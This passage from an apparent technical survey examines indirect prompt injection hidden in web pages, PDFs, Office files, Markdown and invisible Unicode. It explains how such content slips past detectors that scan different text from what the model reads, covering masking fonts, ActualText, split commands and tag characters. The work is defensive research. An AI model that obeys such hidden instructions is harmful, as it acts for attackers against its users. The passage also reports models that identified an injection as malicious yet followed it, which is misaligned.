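| Transparent block | 10 | 9 |
| Script tag | 2 | 0 |
| The other four | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 41 (29%) | 22 (16%) |

If the random draw was even, each carrier appeared on about 18 pages, so Llama followed nearly every instruction in a meta tag. The transparent block often worked and the `display:none` block never did, which is odd because they differ only in a style setting in the source. With so few pages per carrier, an uneven draw may partly explain the difference.

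Because the models received both versions of each page, the study can't show which version is safer. But 42 of the 63 successes came from instructions in meta tags and comments, which exist only in the source, so the models must have read them there. A detector that scanned only the visible text would have received none of those instructions. Newer models have since replaced both tested models, so the success rates are a poor guide to current systems.

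### Injections on the open web

Verma and Yadav planted their own instructions, but Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for instructions that other people had planted. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, and added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet.

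The search produced 31,206 matches, of which 15,387 were confirmed as injections after review. In Common Crawl, 12,075 of 27,860 matches were real injections. The rest included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection, so most detections from phrase matching on these pages would have been false positives.

The confirmed cases in Common Crawl came from 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. This is a lower bound because the search could not find instructions in pictures, would often miss those in other languages or unusual wording, and had no access to pages that a server shows only to AI agents. Most of the injections it found were crude. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. 8,469 injections were meant to make a model produce garbage, and only 13 were meant to extract private data.

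More than half of the injections, 7,887, were in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before the page. The most common was a made-up header called X-AI. Headers are not part of the HTML, so none of the page versions in the survival table contains them, and they reach a model only if the fetching tool passes them on. Khodayari and colleagues accepted every match in a header as genuine without checking its context, which is reasonable because such phrases are unlikely in ordinary headers. Another 1,996 injections were in structured data, mostly blocks that describe a page to search engines. Comments held 675 and page metadata 221. The remaining 4,608 were in HTML elements, where a person might have seen them.

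Khodayari and colleagues opened the pages in headless Chrome in January 2026 to check whether a person could see the instructions. They waited 30 seconds for scripts to run, located each instruction in the DOM, and inspected the element that held it. By then, 1,583 of the instructions were no longer on the pages, and the pages for another 86 would not load. They classed 2,703 of the remaining 2,939 as hidden and 236 as visible.

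| How the element was hidden | Test | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast with the background | Contrast ratio below 4.5 | 2,397 |
| Covered by another element | Which element is on top at that point | 1,860 |
| Outside the visible window | Position compared with the window | 1,802 |
| Tiny text | Font size of 1 pixel or less | 1,358 |
| Tiny element | Width or height of 1 pixel or less | 851 |
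| `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` | Style rule | 281 |
| Clipped or masked | Style rule | 108 |
| Placed behind the page's other layers | Stacking order | 29 |
| Transparent | Style rule | 20 |
| Moved far off the screen | Position or indent | 20 |

The counts add up to 8,726, an average of more than three techniques per hidden instruction. The most common combination was small text, low contrast and an overlapping element.

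Some of these tests are generous about what counts as hidden. The contrast ratio compares the brightness of the lighter colour, $L_1$, with that of the darker, $L_2$, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{contrast ratio} = \frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05}$$

Text in exactly the background's colour has a contrast score of 1, and black on white scores 21. The threshold of 4.5 is the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Most people can read mid-grey text on white that scores 4.48, but the test would count it as hidden. The test for text outside the window has a similar problem. The description of the method doesn't mention scrolling, and without scrolling, a sentence at the bottom of a long page would count as hidden. The true share of hidden instructions is therefore probably lower than 92%, though the 1,358 in tiny text were almost certainly hidden on purpose.

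A developer who switches from `textContent` to the CSS-aware `innerText` to remove hidden injections would still pass most of these instructions to the model. `innerText` and the accessibility tree both drop suppressed text, but only 281 of the 2,703 hidden instructions used suppression. Even if `innerText` in Chrome also dropped all 851 tiny elements, at least 58% of the hidden instructions would have come through with the ordinary text.

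### The same injections in four page formats

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether a page's format affects how often models follow injected instructions. They took 100 pages, each containing a different injection, and gave each page to 13 models in four formats to summarise. They read all 5,200 answers.

| Format | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML stripped | 3.9% | 0.7% |
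| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure, made by a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

They attribute the higher rate for plain text to the loss of evidence that an instruction was hidden. In HTML, a model can see that an instruction is in a comment or under a rule that hides it, whereas in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence. Failed runs, many of them caused by HTML that was too long for the model, lowered the HTML rate but don't account for the difference. In the runs that finished, models followed 1.4% of the injections in HTML, still well below the rate for plain text.

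Plain text may be worse than the table suggests. Stripping the HTML removes comments and headers, so some of the 100 injections probably never reached the models in that format, and the rate among those that did would be higher than 3.9%. The snapshot's low rate could mean that the models used the structure, or that the snapshot left out some of the hidden instructions.

The smallest models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text. The other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. In six runs, a model identified the injection as malicious but still followed it. These results come from a single summarising task, and an agent with tools might do better or worse.

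Whether detectors also do better with the markup left in is a separate question, which tests on browsing agents address.

### Cases that Unit 42 observed

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases from its own monitoring in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026). Several used carriers listed in the survival table. A site offering 3D models had meta tags directing AI systems to a donation page. A running blog had an instruction, positioned off the screen, for an agent to buy a pair of shoes. An AI service's landing page loaded an instruction to sign the user up for a paid plan from a separate script file, so a detector scanning only the page's HTML would have missed it.

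Unit 42 found a much larger share of visible instructions than Khodayari and colleagues did. Plain visible text made up 37.8% of the delivery methods in its data, followed by HTML attributes at just under 20% and suppressed text at 16.9%. Unit 42 gives no totals, and the two samples came from different places. Different definitions may also explain part of the gap, since two of Unit 42's visible cases were in page footers, which the other study's window test could have classed as hidden.

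The most elaborate page advertised military glasses at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Its author had labelled each attempt in the code by technique. The techniques included zero-size text, transparent text, white text on a white background, data attributes, and text inside an SVG image. Another put the instruction in a textarea, a box meant for user input. Under the rules above, `textContent` includes its contents but `innerText` does not.

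Two of the techniques would work against a detector even if it scanned the right version of the page. One split a command across several HTML elements, so a program checking each element separately would find nothing wrong, while a model reading their combined text would receive the whole command. The other kept the instruction encoded until a script decoded it and added it to the page after a delay. A detector that copied the page before then would miss the readable instruction, but an agent that read the page later could see it in full. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker.

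## PDFs: the drawn page and the extracted text

A PDF stores instructions for drawing shapes at fixed positions, and software that needs the text has to reconstruct it from those instructions. The file may not contain its words in readable form, whereas the source of a web page normally does, even when a style rule hides them. Programs reconstruct the text differently, so a detector and a model can receive different words from a PDF that looks the same on every screen.

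### Why drawing and extraction are separate

Each page of a PDF has a content stream, which is a list of drawing commands. A text command supplies a series of numeric character codes, and the font maps each code to a glyph, the shape that appears on the page. A font can assign any code to any glyph, so a viewer can draw a page correctly without any record of which letters the glyphs represent.

Searching, copying and reading aloud all need the letters. The clause of the PDF standard on *Extraction of Text Content* separates the meaning of text from "its rendered appearance" and gives software an order in which to look up each code:

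1. If the font has a ToUnicode table, use it. The table translates codes directly into Unicode, the common numbering system for characters.
2. If it is a simple font with a standard encoding or standard glyph names, translate the code into a glyph name, then find that name in a list published by Adobe.
3. If it is a composite font, a kind built for large character sets, and it uses a standard character collection, translate the code into that collection's identifier, then the identifier into Unicode.

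If all of these fail, the standard lets the program choose a character. Liu and Ming describe one way to do this, which is to treat the code as if it were a Unicode number.

The PDF standard also provides ActualText, an entry that gives the text of a passage directly. An extractor that supports ActualText returns that text instead of the passage's character codes.

Both features have everyday uses. A font may draw "ffl" as one joined shape, and a ToUnicode table can translate that shape's code into three letters, so a search for "waffle" works. But the standard doesn't require the translation to match the shape. If a font draws "R" for a code that its table translates as "A", a person sees "R" and most extractors return "A". Liu and Ming blame document software built on the assumption that the extracted text matches the page. They do not consider the mismatch a defect in PDF, which is older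 than language models.

### Fonts that display one text and store another

In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) exploited this freedom with masking fonts, which draw characters with the shapes of other characters, so the page displayed different text from what the file stored. They used the fonts against plagiarism checkers, search engines and the software that conferences use to assign reviewers, all of which extracted the stored text instead of running OCR on the page.

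Of the attacks by Markwood and colleagues, the one on the plagiarism checker Turnitin most resembles evading an injection detector. A student could store gibberish in a PDF and use a font that displayed it as a copied essay, so the marker would read the essay while Turnitin received the gibberish. Since a similarity score of zero would look suspicious, they scrambled only part of each of ten published papers, aiming for scores between 5% and 15%. An injection detector that scans extracted text would have the same weakness if it protected a model that reads page images.

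For the reviewer attack, Markwood and colleagues rebuilt the INFOCOM conference's reviewer assignment system, using 2,094 papers by 114 committee members. An author could steer a paper towards a chosen reviewer by storing that reviewer's characteristic words in the file while the page showed different ones. In the search-engine test, Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo all indexed five masked papers by their stored text and kept them in their indexes. Google also indexed the papers, but the attack failed there and Google later removed them.

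A masking attack usually needs more than one font, because a masking font of this kind draws each stored character only one way. Tritium's *Noroboto*, a blog post from a legal-software vendor, describes a document that displays "Maryland" but extracts as "Delaware". The first "a" in the stored "Delaware" has to look like a "y" and the second like an "a", so the two letters need different fonts. For whole documents, Markwood and colleagues made about 84 fonts, one for each glyph.

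Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used the same idea to inject prompts into language models. In a TrueType font, an offset called idDelta connects each character code to a glyph:

$$\text{glyph index} = \text{idDelta} + \text{character code}$$

Changing the offset makes a code draw another character's glyph, but the model gets its text from the code, which stays the same. Xiong and colleagues used such fonts to hide prompts that steered answers towards a company's slogan or a political view. In PDFs, the slogan prompts succeeded 70% of the time and the political ones 63%. In web pages, the rates were 47% and 20%.

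They suggest that complex HTML markup interfered with the hidden prompts, while PDF's more static structure preserved them, but they did not isolate the cause. The percentages could come from as few as 30 trials each, in which case the gap between 70% and 63% is two trials. The models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet, are also long out of date. But the font technique doesn't depend on the model, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian cite *PDF Mirage* as an older example of the same mismatch.

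### Four families of extraction gap

Liu and Ming catalogued 25 extraction gaps, in which a page displays one thing and at least one extractor returns another. They tested the gaps on 16 processing stacks. Ten were programs that draw pages and extract text, such as Adobe Acrobat. The other six were pipelines whose only relevant output was text: PyPDF, PDFMiner, LlamaParse, OpenDataLoader, Docling and Unstructured.

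Three of the gaps make an extractor return different text from what the page shows. One alters the ToUnicode table, and seven of the ten programs and all six pipelines returned the false letters. The other two use ActualText, one to replace a whole passage and one to replace single characters. In Liu and Ming's illustration, the page displays "SAFE" and the extractor returns "FRAUD". Each ActualText replacement worked on five of the ten programs and none of the six pipelines. Because ActualText is an accessibility feature, extractors with better accessibility support are more vulnerable to these replacements.

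Eleven gaps hide text from the reader. For each gap, the table gives the number of programs, out of ten, that still extracted the hidden text. The last column is calculated from those counts. If a detector and a model's ingestion stack use different programs from the ten, there are 90 possible pairings. When $k$ programs extract a hidden passage, the model receives it but the detector does not in $k(10-k)$ of those pairings.

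| How the text is hidden | Programs that extracted it | Pairings with a blind spot, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-zero font size | 10 | 0 |
| Fully transparent | 10 | 0 |
| Squeezed to almost no width | 10 | 0 |
| White on a white background | 9 | 9 |
| Drawn in a mode that paints nothing | 9 | 9 |
| Covered by a later shape | 9 | 9 |
| Used as a mask for other drawing | 9 | 9 |
| Flattened to zero height | 9 | 9 |
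| Outside the area where drawing is allowed | 8 | 16 |
| On a layer that the file switches off | 6 | 24 |
| Off the page | 3 | 21 |

White text, the best-known way to hide a prompt, is a poor way to get past a detector that scans extracted text. Nine of the ten programs and all six pipelines extracted it, so the detector would usually receive the text. Text on a switched-off layer creates more blind spots because some programs extract it and others don't. Extraction of off-page text may vary even more, since a PDF can define more than one boundary for a page. The tests for *PhantomLint* (2025), a tool that looks for hidden prompts, used text outside each of two such boundaries.

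Three gaps concern reading order. A PDF places each piece of text at given coordinates, and the order of the commands often depends on the program that wrote the file. A person reads the six items in Liu and Ming's two-column PDF from A to F, but six of the ten programs returned them in the order the file stores them: A, C, E, B, D, F. Every word is present and visible, but a value can end up beside the wrong label. Extractors can avoid this error by working out the order from the coordinates.

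The remaining eight gaps come from font decoding. In some, the PDF uses a Type 3 font, in which a small drawing program produces each glyph, and has no ToUnicode table. An extractor may then guess the letters from the glyphs' names, which can be misleading. In one test file, the page displays "ABC" and some extractors return "CAB". In other gaps, the description of a composite font is missing a field. Viewers tolerate the omission, but some extractors then read the codes in pairs and turn visible English letters into Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Depending on the gap, between two and nine of the ten programs returned the wrong text.

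Fourteen of the 25 gaps hide no text on the page, so a filter that removes white, tiny or transparent text has nothing to remove. These are the three replaced meanings, the three reading orders and the eight font-decoding faults. ActualText and ToUnicode are more useful for injection than the others because they can supply an entire instruction that is not on the page. Changing the reading order only rearranges visible words, and a font-decoding fault usually produces a short corrupted string. These two may be more useful for hiding an instruction from a detector, by scrambling the detector's copy of words that the model receives intact.

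### How Liu and Ming found and tested the gaps

Liu and Ming began with the Arlington PDF Model, a set of machine-readable tables describing the objects and rules of the format. They used a language model to suggest where programs might interpret the rules differently, then tested these hypotheses by generating 532 groups of test files and running them through several open-source PDF programs. In 154 groups, at least two programs produced different pictures or text, and in 72 the text differed. The researchers merged groups with a common cause and kept only those with a stable displayed page and misleading extracted text, which left 25 gaps. Because of this filtering, the catalogue is not a complete list of what can go wrong.

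Each program then extracted text from 25 one-page PDFs, one for each gap. Acrobat exposed the fewest gaps, 9, and Pdfium, the engine in Chrome's PDF viewer, exposed the most, 22. Acrobat's count is lower partly because its text export failed on several of the font-decoding files, and Liu and Ming did not count a failed export as an exposed gap.

A detector needs an extractor that matches the model's, even if its text matches the page poorly. On at least 13 of the 25 files, Pdfium returned misleading text and Acrobat did not. If a model's ingestion stack used Pdfium, a detector scanning Acrobat's output would miss whatever Pdfium had added or replaced, so Acrobat's low count doesn't make it the better source of text.

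Liu and Ming also tested seven commercial services through their official APIs, using the most capable models that accepted PDFs in March 2026. For some tests, the model had to summarise a short news article whose extracted text contained an extra false claim. For others, it had to answer a question about a short field in the document. For instance, a page displayed the review code LARK-27, but an extractor could return LARK-27XQ9.

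Liu and Ming ran each of the 36 combinations of gap and task ten times on each service. They counted a gap as exposed if the service presented the false claim or answer as the document's content at least once. Each service exposed between 12 and 21 of the 25 gaps.

Of the 169 combinations counted as exposed under the one-success rule, 161 succeeded in at least eight of ten runs. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since even ten successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

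As a control, Liu and Ming removed the gap from each document but left the visible page and the prompt unchanged. They ran 36 combinations five times on each of seven services, and none of the 1,260 runs produced the attacker's claim or answer. The models are therefore very unlikely to have invented the false answers.

The planted text consisted of ordinary claims and answers, not commands. The results therefore indicate how often a service passed the text to its model and the model used it as content, but not how often a model would obey an instruction delivered in the same way.

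### The same model behind different services

The number of exposed gaps depended on how the PDF reached the model. Liu and Ming repeated the tests through each vendor's web chat, with these results:

| Model | Gaps exposed through official API | Gaps exposed through web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen-Long (web chat used Qwen 3.5) | 17 | 13 |
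| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

Gemini's web chat probably read short PDFs as page images, but the gaps returned with a much longer file. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, showed four more gaps in web chat than through the API.

Tests of GPT-5.4 found 21 gaps through OpenAI's own API but 17 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Off-page text, near-zero font sizes, text flattened to zero height and the two-column reading order did not work on Azure, while the replaced meanings and font-decoding faults mostly still did. Azure may clean up text with unusual geometry before the model receives it. A detector whose extractor dropped the same text would suit Azure but miss text that reaches the model through OpenAI's API, even though both services nominally run the same model.

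Moving to another cloud service doesn't always change the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exposed 15 gaps both through Anthropic's API and through Amazon Bedrock. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 exposed the same 15, despite large differences in capability, which suggests that all three models received text from the same extraction software. GPT-5.5 exposed 18 gaps, three fewer than GPT-5.4. The three it no longer exposed were off-page, tiny and flattened text, which had also stopped working on Azure.

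The gaps also occur when a model runs on the user's own computer. Liu and Ming inspected the text that two desktop applications placed in the model's context, and found 16 gaps in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. Both applications extract the text before the local model receives anything, so the choice of model doesn't affect the extraction.

### One file, seven loaders

Many developers build document applications with LangChain, a framework that offers several PDF loaders, each wrapping a different extractor. Liu and Ming ran two test files through seven of these loaders. The first file displayed LARK-27, with the suffix XQ9 flattened to zero height. The second displayed ABC in a Type 3 font without a ToUnicode table.

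| Loader's extractor | File displaying LARK-27 | File displaying ABC |
|---|---|---|
| PyPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | Glyph names, in the order C, A, B |
| PyMuPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | CAB |
| PyPDFium2 | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| PDFMiner | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| Docling | XQ9LARK-27 | Glyph names, in the order C, A, B |
| OpenDataLoader | LARK-27 | Nothing |
| Unstructured | LARK-27X | ABC |

If a company builds its detector on OpenDataLoader and its agent on PyPDF, the detector scans LARK-27 while the agent reads LARK-27XQ9. If the suffix XQ9 were an instruction, the detector would pass the file as clean because it never received that text.

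This is an inference from the loader outputs. Liu and Ming compared the displayed page with what the model received. They also tried scanners and filters for suspicious PDFs, but did not pair a detector with an agent that used a different extractor. Results might also differ between a long instruction and a three-character suffix. Kimi's service removed many hidden paragraphs but let through short suffixes hidden in the same ways.

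OpenDataLoader omits the suffix on purpose, because one of its safety filters removes text flattened to zero height. The filter protects a model that reads OpenDataLoader's output. But if only the detector's input is filtered, the detector misses an attack hidden this way and the model still reads it. If the roles were swapped, a detector built on PyPDF would scan three extra characters that an agent built on OpenDataLoader never reads.

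Seven loaders give 42 ways to pair a detector with an agent that uses a different loader. In 11 of these pairings, the agent reads at least part of the suffix that the detector did not receive. Docling returns the whole suffix but moves it to the front, so a detector that looks for an exact phrase could miss it even though every character is in the detector's input.

In the second file, a person and an agent built on PyPDFium2 both read ABC, but OpenDataLoader returns nothing. An instruction printed in the same kind of font might reach the agent while a detector built on OpenDataLoader received an empty page. Fonts without a reliable ToUnicode table are common in academic papers written with LaTeX, so a detector can't treat their presence alone as a sign of attack.

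ActualText could cause the most serious blind spot of this kind. GPT-5.4's API exposed all three replaced-meaning gaps, while none of the six text pipelines returned ActualText replacements. If a company had scanned a PDF with any of those pipelines and then uploaded it to GPT-5.4, the scan would have covered the harmless visible sentence while the model read the replacement. A person checking the page would also have seen only the harmless sentence. This scenario also combines two of Liu and Ming's results, which the study did not test together.

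An operator who can't see the text a hosted service extracts from a PDF can still probe it with a test file. Liu and Ming made a four-page file from four of the gaps, and each of the 16 stacks extracted different text from it. Sending such a file to both the detector's extractor and the hosted model would reveal many disagreements between them. It would not reliably identify the service's software, because the service may clean up the text or switch to OCR. In one test of Kimi's web chat, the final answer did not match the output of the PDF library that the chat reported using.

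### Tests from autumn 2026

In November 2026, hidden PDF text was still reaching current assistants. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex two algebra quizzes that looked identical on the page. The extractable text of one quiz also contained a sixth problem and several instructions for AI systems, and it listed two of the visible questions in reverse order.

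When asked for an answer sheet, both assistants solved the visible problems in printed order and then the sixth. They did not visibly follow the other hidden instructions. Both noted that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page, so they had probably compared the text with a rendered image. Howard ran each quiz once per assistant, which shows that the text got through but not how often it would. A detector might have flagged the hidden commands, but the algebra problem looked like any other question on the quiz.

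Word, Excel and PowerPoint files have similar problems. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, planted unique strings throughout test files and ran ten common extractors on them. Li found 31 places where at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees by default. In 19, the extractor returned hidden text, and in 12 it dropped visible text.

The extractors also disagreed with each other. In Word files, python-docx dropped six kinds of visible text, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes, while Apache Tika dropped only one. A detector built on python-docx could therefore miss a visible instruction that an agent using Tika would read. A footer wouldn't look suspicious either, since Li found one in 56% of a sample of 1,000 ordinary Word documents.

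Li arranged three text boxes on a PowerPoint slide so that the slide displayed "Contractor indemnifies Client", but common extractors read the boxes in a different order and returned "Client indemnifies Contractor". In Excel, most extractors ignored number formats, so a cell that displayed $1,000 could reach the model as 1,000,000.

Li turned these differences into five attacks and tried each one ten times on eight products, as deployed in October 2026. The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, and at least one worked against each product. All 50 trials against Gemini's chat assistant succeeded, although its web chat had exposed none of the 25 gaps in short PDFs. The two tests were months apart, but the contrast suggests that an assistant may read page images for one file type and extracted text for another. Li's files contained no instructions, so an injection detector would have had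 nothing to flag even if it had received the same text as the model.

### Document metadata

A PDF can also carry metadata outside its pages, such as a title, an author, a subject and keywords. Liu and Ming leave metadata out of their 25 gaps, which cover only differences between a drawn page and its extracted text. A loader may return metadata separately from the page text, and the developer's code then determines whether it goes into the prompt. If the agent's code adds the title and the detector scans only the page text, the detector misses any instruction in the title. Software that looks for hidden text on the page will not find that instruction either, and Liu and Ming's own scanner missed a sample that used metadata.

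### Papers under review, court filings and résumés

Most publicly reported cases involve white or tiny text. Lrytas' *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026), an article on a Lithuanian news site, reports that in 2025 the journal *Nature* found 18 computer science preprints with concealed instructions for AI reviewers. The preprints' authors listed affiliations with 44 institutions in 11 countries. Some of the instructions demanded a positive review, and others asked the model not to mention the paper's faults. These are only the preprints that *Nature* found, so they don't show how common concealed instructions are in preprints generally.

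Courts have begun to punish the practice. Lrytas reports that in May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,250 reais for using white-on-white text that told an AI system how to assess their case. In August, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reported a similar attempt in the United States by a plaintiff suing the New York Bariatric Group, who had used white text in a 3-point font. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) adds that the judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked the plaintiff's right to file electronically.

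Cases like these probably overrepresent white text, because anyone can expose it by copying the page into a text editor. An ActualText replacement could go unnoticed if the program used to copy the text ignores it.

Job applicants also hide text in résumés for AI screening software to read. Li considers such cases especially risky because the person who looks at the document may not be the one who acts on the model's assessment. A recruiter who sees only a score has no reason to open the file and compare it with what the model read.

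## Markdown and invisible characters

Markdown is plain text formatted with punctuation. For example, a hash sign starts a heading, and double asterisks around a word make it bold. People on GitHub use it for documentation, bug reports and discussions. A program converts the raw text into HTML, which a browser renders as a page. People normally read the rendered page, but most agents receive the raw text, including parts that the page leaves out.

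According to GitHub's *Basic writing and formatting syntax*, writers can keep content off the page by putting it in an HTML comment. Alt text goes in square brackets before an image's address and normally does not appear beside the image. A link can have a title, which a browser shows only while the cursor is over the link. A writer can also put a link's address and title on a separate line, called a reference definition, which the page never displays. A definition that no link uses has no visible effect. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, used reference-style links.

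Text can also be hidden by matching its colour to the page. Nakibly and Babo list LaTeX, the notation for formulas, as a hiding place because it has a colour command that can do this. White text would probably be visible in GitHub's dark theme. GitHub removes inline CSS from Markdown, but package registries, documentation sites and previews in code editors apply it, so a sentence in a project's README (its introductory file) can be visible on one site and hidden on another.

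| Where the text is | Raw Markdown | Text copied from the displayed page | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Yes | No | No |
| Link title | Yes | No | Only with the cursor over the link |
| Reference definition that no link uses | Yes | No | No |
| Alt text | Yes | No | Not normally |
| White LaTeX on a white page | Yes | Likely | No |
| HTML comment inside a block of code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

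If an agent reads raw Markdown but its detector scans the displayed page, the detector misses everything marked "No" in the last two columns. Scanning the raw text fixes this. If the agent reads the displayed page instead, a detector that scans the raw text also checks text the agent never sees. GitHub has a lot of such text. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million items and found hidden text in 4.9 million of them, after filtering out routine markers left by bots.

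The case in the last row of the table is easy to get wrong when writing a filter. GitHub displays code exactly as typed, so a comment inside a code block is visible. A filter that deletes everything between comment markers, without checking for code blocks, removes text that people can see. If only the detector's copy goes through that filter, the detector will miss any instruction in that text, while the model will still read it.

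Attackers already hide prompt injections in comments. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public repositories whose workflows used AI tools from several vendors. One attempt was in a comment that the browser did not display. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes a flaw that let hidden comments control Copilot Chat's answers.

### Characters that no font draws

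An HTML comment is readable in the source, but invisible Unicode characters may not show up even there. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 characters from Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories and found that 130 had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a CSV file, though some might show up in other programs.

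| Characters | Ordinary use | How they can carry a message |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Some flag emoji | One stands for each ordinary letter, digit or punctuation mark |
| Zero-width characters | Joining or separating letters in Persian and Indic scripts; combining emoji | Two of them serve as 0 and 1, and eight in a row make a letter |
| Variation selectors | Changing the look of the character before them | There are 256, enough for every value of a byte |

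*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that security researchers have known since 2024 that several leading models read tag characters as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. The paper uses tag characters for a benign purpose, hiding them in an assignment brief to help an instructor recognise answers that students have copied from a model.

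Variation selectors also reach models. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the tokenizers it tested turned more than 90% of the selectors into four tokens each. At a quarter of a character per token, a long run of selectors should stand out to a detector that uses the characters-per-token test from *Broken-Token*, provided the detector's own tokenizer keeps them.

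Since May 2025, GitHub (2025) has displayed a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text and advised people to open them in an editor that highlights it. The warning helps a person notice the characters but does not change what a detector scans.

### Why the order of cleaning matters

Many systems delete invisible characters before processing text. If someone posts a friendly comment with a message hidden in tag characters after the last word, the result depends on whether the software cleans the copy the detector scans, the copy the model reads, or both. The same is true of OpenDataLoader's filter for PDFs.

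| Software removes the characters from | Detector scans the message | Model reads the message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither copy | Yes | Yes | No mismatch, but the detector has to recognise encoded text |
| The detector's copy | No | Yes | Blind spot |
| The model's copy | Yes | No | Surplus text and perhaps a false alarm |
| Both copies | No | No | The threat is gone |

A detector's tokenizer can cause the same failure without a cleaning step. Many small classifiers build on BERT, a family of language models whose standard tokenizer deletes control and format characters, including tag and zero-width characters. Such a detector receives the full text, so this is not strictly a blind spot, but its tokenizer discards the hidden message before classification. The message then reaches the language model undetected.

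The safest order is to clean the text first, then scan exactly what will go to the model. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, similarly advises treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until it has been classified again. Software can also convert tag characters back into ordinary letters for the detector, because each tag character's code point is a fixed distance from that of the letter it copies.

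Cleaning also has to cover the right characters. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, describes five cleaning steps for untrusted text. They remove zero-width characters and characters that reverse text direction, but the list does not include tag characters or variation selectors, so a message hidden in either would pass through. The last step adds a zero-width character to stop untrusted text from closing a quoted block, so a detector that flagged every zero-width character would also flag the framework's own output.

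GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how the Agentic Workflows system cleans an issue or comment before giving it to the agent. The system converts HTML tags to text in parentheses, normalises Unicode and removes control characters. Unicode normalisation alone would not be enough, because it ordinarily leaves tag characters in place. After the agent finishes, a second AI agent checks the proposed changes along with a file containing the original prompt. That file probably omits anything the first agent fetched during the run, although the check may still catch the effects of the fetched content in the proposed changes.

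### Whether models act on invisible text

A model can receive invisible characters without obeying them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) asked five models 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a different answer. The tests, which produced 8,308 answers, varied the encoding (tag or zero-width characters), how much the prompt explained about it, and whether the model could run Python code.

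| Model | Followed the hidden instruction without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

These averages overstate the danger from an ordinary web page or document, because in three-quarters of the conditions the prompt mentioned the hidden characters or explained how to decode them. Without such a hint, the models followed at most 1.1% of the instructions when they could not run code, and between 0% and 11% when they could. An attacker who controls only a document could put the explanation there, but a detector could find it if it were in plain text.

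Given both a hint and Python, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in tag characters. GPT-5.2 followed almost none of the tag-character instructions but about 70% of those written in zero-width characters. The percentages are dated because newer models have replaced most of the five tested, but the contrast is a good reason not to build a filter around one model's weakness.

The Python results also affect where a detector should be placed. A model that uses code to decode a message may print it in ordinary letters, and a detector that screens every tool output would then receive the decoded text.

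### A census of hidden text on GitHub

In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published the first large study of how people use hidden text on GitHub. They collected all 95 million public issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) created between June and September 2026. They then added about 47.6 million items from an archive of public activity, including comments and dating back to August 2025, for a total of 142.7 million.

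They first searched one month of items for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false positives. Fifty-three of those contained ordinary English that happened to match, such as "new instructions". Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of filters and detectors. The rest included anti-AI notices, checklists and games. Phrase matching had worked much better on the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 43% of their matches in Common Crawl. Many programmers discuss prompt injection on GitHub, and a detector trained on typical attack wording would probably raise many of the same false alarms there.

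Nakibly and Babo therefore searched for hidden text instead of specific wording. Their program extracted HTML comments, skipping those that GitHub displays inside code, and found hidden text in 4.9 million items. A fast language model flagged 34,448 of these as possible instructions to an AI agent, and a stronger model kept 13,141.

More than half of those, 7,890, contained only text that GitHub had copied from a project's template. If a template contains a hidden note to contributors' agents, the note appears in every pull request as though the contributor had written it. Nakibly and Babo found this text by comparing each item with past versions of the project's templates. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281 as hidden text directed at AI, or 16 per million items.

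| Purpose | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
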